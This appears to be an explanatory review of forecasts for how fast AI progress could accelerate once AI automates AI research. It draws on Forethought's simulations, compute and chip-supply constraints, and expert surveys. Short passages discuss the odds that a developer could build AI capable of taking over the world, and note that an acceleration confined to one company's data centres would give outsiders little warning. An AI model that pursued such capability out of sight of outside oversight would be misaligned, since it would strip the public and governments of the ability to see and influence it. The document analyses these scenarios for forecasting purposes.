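Forethought's lowest estimate of the ceiling still leaves room for a millionfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That gain would take about 12.6 years at 3-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured for pretraining, or about 15 months at ten times that speed, provided the speed holds. Researchers simulate the loop to estimate how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, and whether it then keeps accelerating or slows down.

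### The first year on fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, from the same 2025 Forethought paper as their estimate of the ceiling, begins when a developer deploys AI that can do all of AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so the developer has 900 times as much research labour. The amount of compute stays fixed from then on.

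Each run of the simulation draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour on the pace, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, sets how much progress speeds up as the workforce grows. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so at p = 0.3 progress is 23% faster. The value is low because researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.6) and because labour has only half the weight in research, with experiments making up the rest.

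The simulation moves forward one doubling at a time:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With the median inputs, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. r falls a little after every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

A doubling here means any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. Forethought assumes that software was recently doubling every three months on this measure. It starts from the 8- or 9-month doubling time for training efficiency, shortens it to six months to allow for improvements after pretraining, and then halves that because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling after automation takes 11 days.

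This table gives the share of simulations in which several years of progress fit into a short period.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace, including the contribution from growing compute. Forethought attributes half of that progress to compute, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvements to produce three years' worth of overall progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

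### What the 57% depends on

The table below shows how many years' worth of progress occur in the fastest twelve months, calculated from Forethought's equations for several starting speeds and values of r. The other two inputs are set to their medians. The ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, which Forethought converts to eleven years' worth of progress.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
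|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.7 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 32-fold | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |

With r at 2.4, software gets close to the ceiling within about a year of taking off, so the ceiling largely determines the total. The loop that starts with only a twofold speed-up takes longer to accelerate. Its first year brings less than three years' worth of progress, and the nine years' worth come later.

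In the median case, the initial jump in speed matters far more than the acceleration that follows. Progress starts at 8 times its old pace, peaks at about 11 times, and then slows as r falls. Unlike what most people imagine as an "intelligence explosion", progress would speed up suddenly and then stay at roughly the new pace for a year or so.

The evidence for the size of that jump is mostly opinion. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers, who estimated that 900 times the labour would speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. The geometric mean of their estimates was 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. In the same survey, separate estimates for each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, implied 28. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will have found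 many of the easy improvements before full automation. Some of the speed-up may already have happened, since Forethought measures it against 2020–2024 and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026.

Forethought reaches its median for r by making five adjustments to 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8 to allow for more capable researchers, then raises it to 4 to include improvements after pretraining. It then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because training runs stop growing too, and to 1.2 because developers will have used up more of the easy ideas by the time AI takes over the research.

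The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, attributing two-thirds of research effort to compute and then holding compute fixed lowered r by about three-quarters. The same proportional cut here would take r from 4 to 1, and the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range. With an eightfold initial speed-up, software would then match the recent overall pace in the first year, delivering about one year's worth of progress without new chips, but progress would be slowing down throughout.

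The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments at 1, so extra labour always helps. If it were 2/3, the fourfold ceiling from the earlier table would apply no matter how much labour AI supplied. Forethought acknowledges that this assumption is important.

Two variants test other simplifications. One makes developers retrain their models from scratch, which hardly changes the results. The other has AI speed up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, largely because the simulation starts earlier, when Forethought assumes that r is higher and the ceiling is further away. Forethought says its main conclusion survives, and it does for three years of progress in one year, the chance of which stays near 60%. But the estimate for ten years of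 progress is not very informative, because it nearly doubles when the starting point moves.

Forethought describes its analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The analysis doesn't model a radically new kind of AI or the possibility that current methods stop working soon after automation, so it probably underestimates the chance of very fast and very slow outcomes.

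### An explosion can be slow

Chan and colleagues get a faster acceleration by holding r constant, using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

That result also depends on the starting speed. In the earlier example with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, the first doubling takes three months, and the pace rises tenfold in 40 months. If the first doubling took one month, the same rise would take 13 months.

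When r is just above 1, acceleration can be too slow to notice. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth whose rate keeps rising, however gradually. At his central estimate of 1.07, cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, must grow about 20,000-fold before the pace of progress doubles. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, the pace takes more than four and a half years to double. Some of the 49% of his simulations that count as explosions would therefore look like steady growth for years, and new chips would probably change the pace more than the feedback loop would.

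### When progress has to follow the chips

If r is below 1, software can't keep up its pace on fixed chips, but it can when the number of chips grows. Let g stand for the growth rate of efficiency and c for that of compute. AI research labour then grows at c + g, and g stays constant only if this exactly offsets the rising difficulty of new ideas:

λ × (c + g) = β × g

Solving for g gives g = c × r / (1 − r), the result from the theory section. This table shows the software doubling time that follows at two rates of hardware growth. The first is roughly the rate in 2026, and the second is Davidson's guess for world spending on AI compute.

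| r | Compute doubles every 7 months | Compute doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 3 years |
| 0.3 | 16 months | 7 years |

Even with r at 0.5, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year if physical compute doubles every seven months, close to the tenfold annual growth that Forethought gives for recent years. If physical compute doubles only every three years, effective compute grows 1.6-fold a year at the same r.

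New chips help even more if researchers also use them for experiments. This example uses Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.95 for staff and compute together, with a weight of one-third on labour. If all uses of compute grow at rate c and software improves at rate g, research effort grows at c + g/3, because better algorithms multiply only the labour. Software improves at 0.95 times that rate, so g = 1.4 × c. Software therefore advances faster than hardware when the chip supply is growing, even though this loop has an effective r of about 0.3 on fixed chips.

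Software progress takes time to settle at these rates. Near the settled rate, the remaining gap halves over a period equal to compute's doubling time divided by λ. If λ is 0.6, that period is about a year when compute doubles every seven months, and five years when it doubles every three years. So if hardware grows slowly, a burst of progress after automation could take many years to fade, and AI might change enormously in the meantime.

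### How fast the chips can come

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year in 2026, or doubling about every seven months. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 400. Even if each chip became ten times as good, developers would have to buy, house and power nearly 40 times as many chips.

At first, chip-makers can meet some of the demand by switching production from other goods to AI chips. Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that AI accounted for around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, at the time they wrote. Fewer than three doublings would take that share to 100%. They noted that TSMC's revenue was only about $100 billion a year, so AI companies could afford to outbid phone makers long before they could justify a large building programme.

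After that, growth needs new factories, which take years to build and equip. The chips also need fast memory, which is made in separate factories, as well as power stations and grid connections. A shortage of any one of these would delay the rest.

Money may also become the limit. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain compute. Investment can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share that investors and governments will tolerate.

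### Slower loops through hardware

AI could also make the supply of compute grow faster. Automated researchers could design better chips, which would run more of them. AI and robots could take over work in chip factories, power stations and mines. And more useful AI earns more money, which pays for more chips.

These loops add to the one through software. Suppose AI researchers work on both algorithms and chip designs. If research labour grows at rate n, software and chips each improve at n times their own return to research. The number of AI researchers that a fixed number of chips can support grows at the sum of these two rates. If the two returns add up to more than 1, research labour grows faster than n, and progress accelerates. For example, if both returns are 0.6, neither loop could accelerate progress alone, but together they could because their returns add up to 1.2.

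Past returns in chip research were high, at about 5 for graphics chips by Davidson's estimate. If AI researchers working with existing laboratories and equipment achieved even a small part of that, it would make up for weak returns in software. But chips are closer to their physical limits now than in 2006, when the data begin, so the estimate may overstate future returns.

The hardware loops are slower mainly because each round includes years of manufacturing and construction. They can still bring huge gains, but they can't complete several rounds in one year unless the rounds get shorter.

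*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and how higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

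The 5% figure is striking because it implies that software research doesn't have to sustain the acceleration by itself if AI also gives a little help to the industries that supply it. The six-year figure is less reliable because it comes from what the economists call a simple simulation, and a model can reach infinity by a given date even though no real factory could. The economists find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues, who include two of the same economists, point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

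Adding investment makes an acceleration more likely, but also easier for outsiders to see and influence. Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If chip production grew rapidly before AI became dangerous, everyone would know that AI was transforming the economy, progress would depend on how fast new factories could be built, and ASML and the Dutch government could influence what happened next. Outsiders would have much less warning of a feedback loop inside one company's data centres.

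### One question that divides the experts

Much of the disagreement about whether software progress can accelerate without more hardware is about how much more slowly researchers would make progress with a tenth of the compute, which they can judge only from experience.

The AI Futures Project asked AI researchers a version of this question for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. According to Forethought, the researchers expected progress to be 40% slower. Greenblatt guessed, based partly on informal polls, that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly after adapting to the shortage. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute implies that they would work 4.7 times more slowly.

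Greenblatt's other inputs show how much this matters. He estimates that each year algorithms improve 3- to 4-fold, research compute grows 4-fold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after allowing for quality and duplication. The following results assume that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and compute stays fixed from now on.

| Source of the estimate | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Weight on compute | Effective r on fixed chips |
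|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* interviews | 1.7-fold | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Greenblatt | 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill's spending shares | 4.7-fold | 0.67 | 0.4 |

With the same growth rates, progress could accelerate strongly, narrowly fail to accelerate, or quickly die out, depending only on the answer to that question. None of the answers is a measurement. The interviews ask people to imagine a situation that hardly any of them have worked in, and the spending shares reflect the value of compute only if companies divide their budgets well. The trial of different compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed would provide a measurement.

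Greenblatt puts the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. He defines this as an accelerating loop that takes effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend, or about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. He later acknowledged an error in the calculation published with this estimate, and the corrected result is the 0.9 in the table. It rises to about 1 if, as he guesses, each doubling of efficiency adds slightly more than a doubling of labour. Even odds are reasonable because the result is so close to the threshold.

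He and Mallen are more confident that a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, they estimate a probability of about 75% that this is feasible and about 60% that it will happen. The 75% is higher than the 50% because an accelerating loop is only one way to get there. A single jump in research speed, a large purchase of existing chips, or a new method like the one behind reasoning models might also be enough.

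A commenter on their post thought these odds too high. The commenter argued that AI has advanced because developers scaled up chips, spending and algorithms together. Chip production has always grown more slowly than algorithms improved, so past trends already reflect that limit, and the commenter saw no particular reason for the gap to widen just as AI becomes powerful. Fully automating research would be such a reason if labour mattered enough to progress, so the dispute again depends on how much compute matters.

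### Surveys and public statements

The broadest and oldest survey, conducted by email in 2017, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the chance of an intelligence explosion. According to *intelligence explosion* (2018), an encyclopedia-style article, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 21% about even, and 50% unlikely or quite unlikely. The answers predate ChatGPT by five years and don't separate software from hardware. They mainly show that specialists were divided over the idea before there was much evidence about it.

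In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, was 8%.

The experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% are far below Forethought's 57%, but Forethought assumes that AI has already taken over all of the research. If Forethought's 57% were right and a threefold acceleration required full automation, the experts' figure would imply a 35% chance of full automation in time, and the superforecasters' figure a 14% chance. The forecasts may therefore reflect expectations about when automation will arrive as much as expectations about what happens afterwards. They also predate METR's finding about Anthropic, which covers only one company but makes 8% look low.

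Forecasts of what follows automation differ widely. Forethought calculates that its simulation gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. At the other end, it cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. At a rate of 3-fold a year, that is about two years of progress. Both sides accept that automation could speed up research, so they could only settle the disagreement by watching what happened after the first tenfold gain.

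The most prominent recent statement is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. They say that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. The paper's more than 20 contributors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the contributors wrote in a personal capacity and that a University of Cambridge programme published the paper.

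The paper gives no probability for an explosion. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with one, but calls that evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Pachocki and Clark have seen internal results that outsiders haven't, so their signatures are some evidence that the idea looks credible to people inside the companies. Their signatures are weak evidence about r, because the paper relies on the same public estimates others use and reports no new measurements of compute or labour.

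Experts can consider things the models leave out, such as how research teams cope with shortages or how good AI's ideas have become. But the experts here are only partly independent of one another. Davidson worked on Forethought's simulation, the model of the wider economy and the September paper. Greenblatt reviewed two of the three, and Tadepalli thanks Davidson, Trammell and Cunningham for comments on his own work. Those who put the odds near 50% are often weighing the same few datasets. The superforecasters had fewer ties to this group and were more doubtful, though they also had less direct experience of the research.
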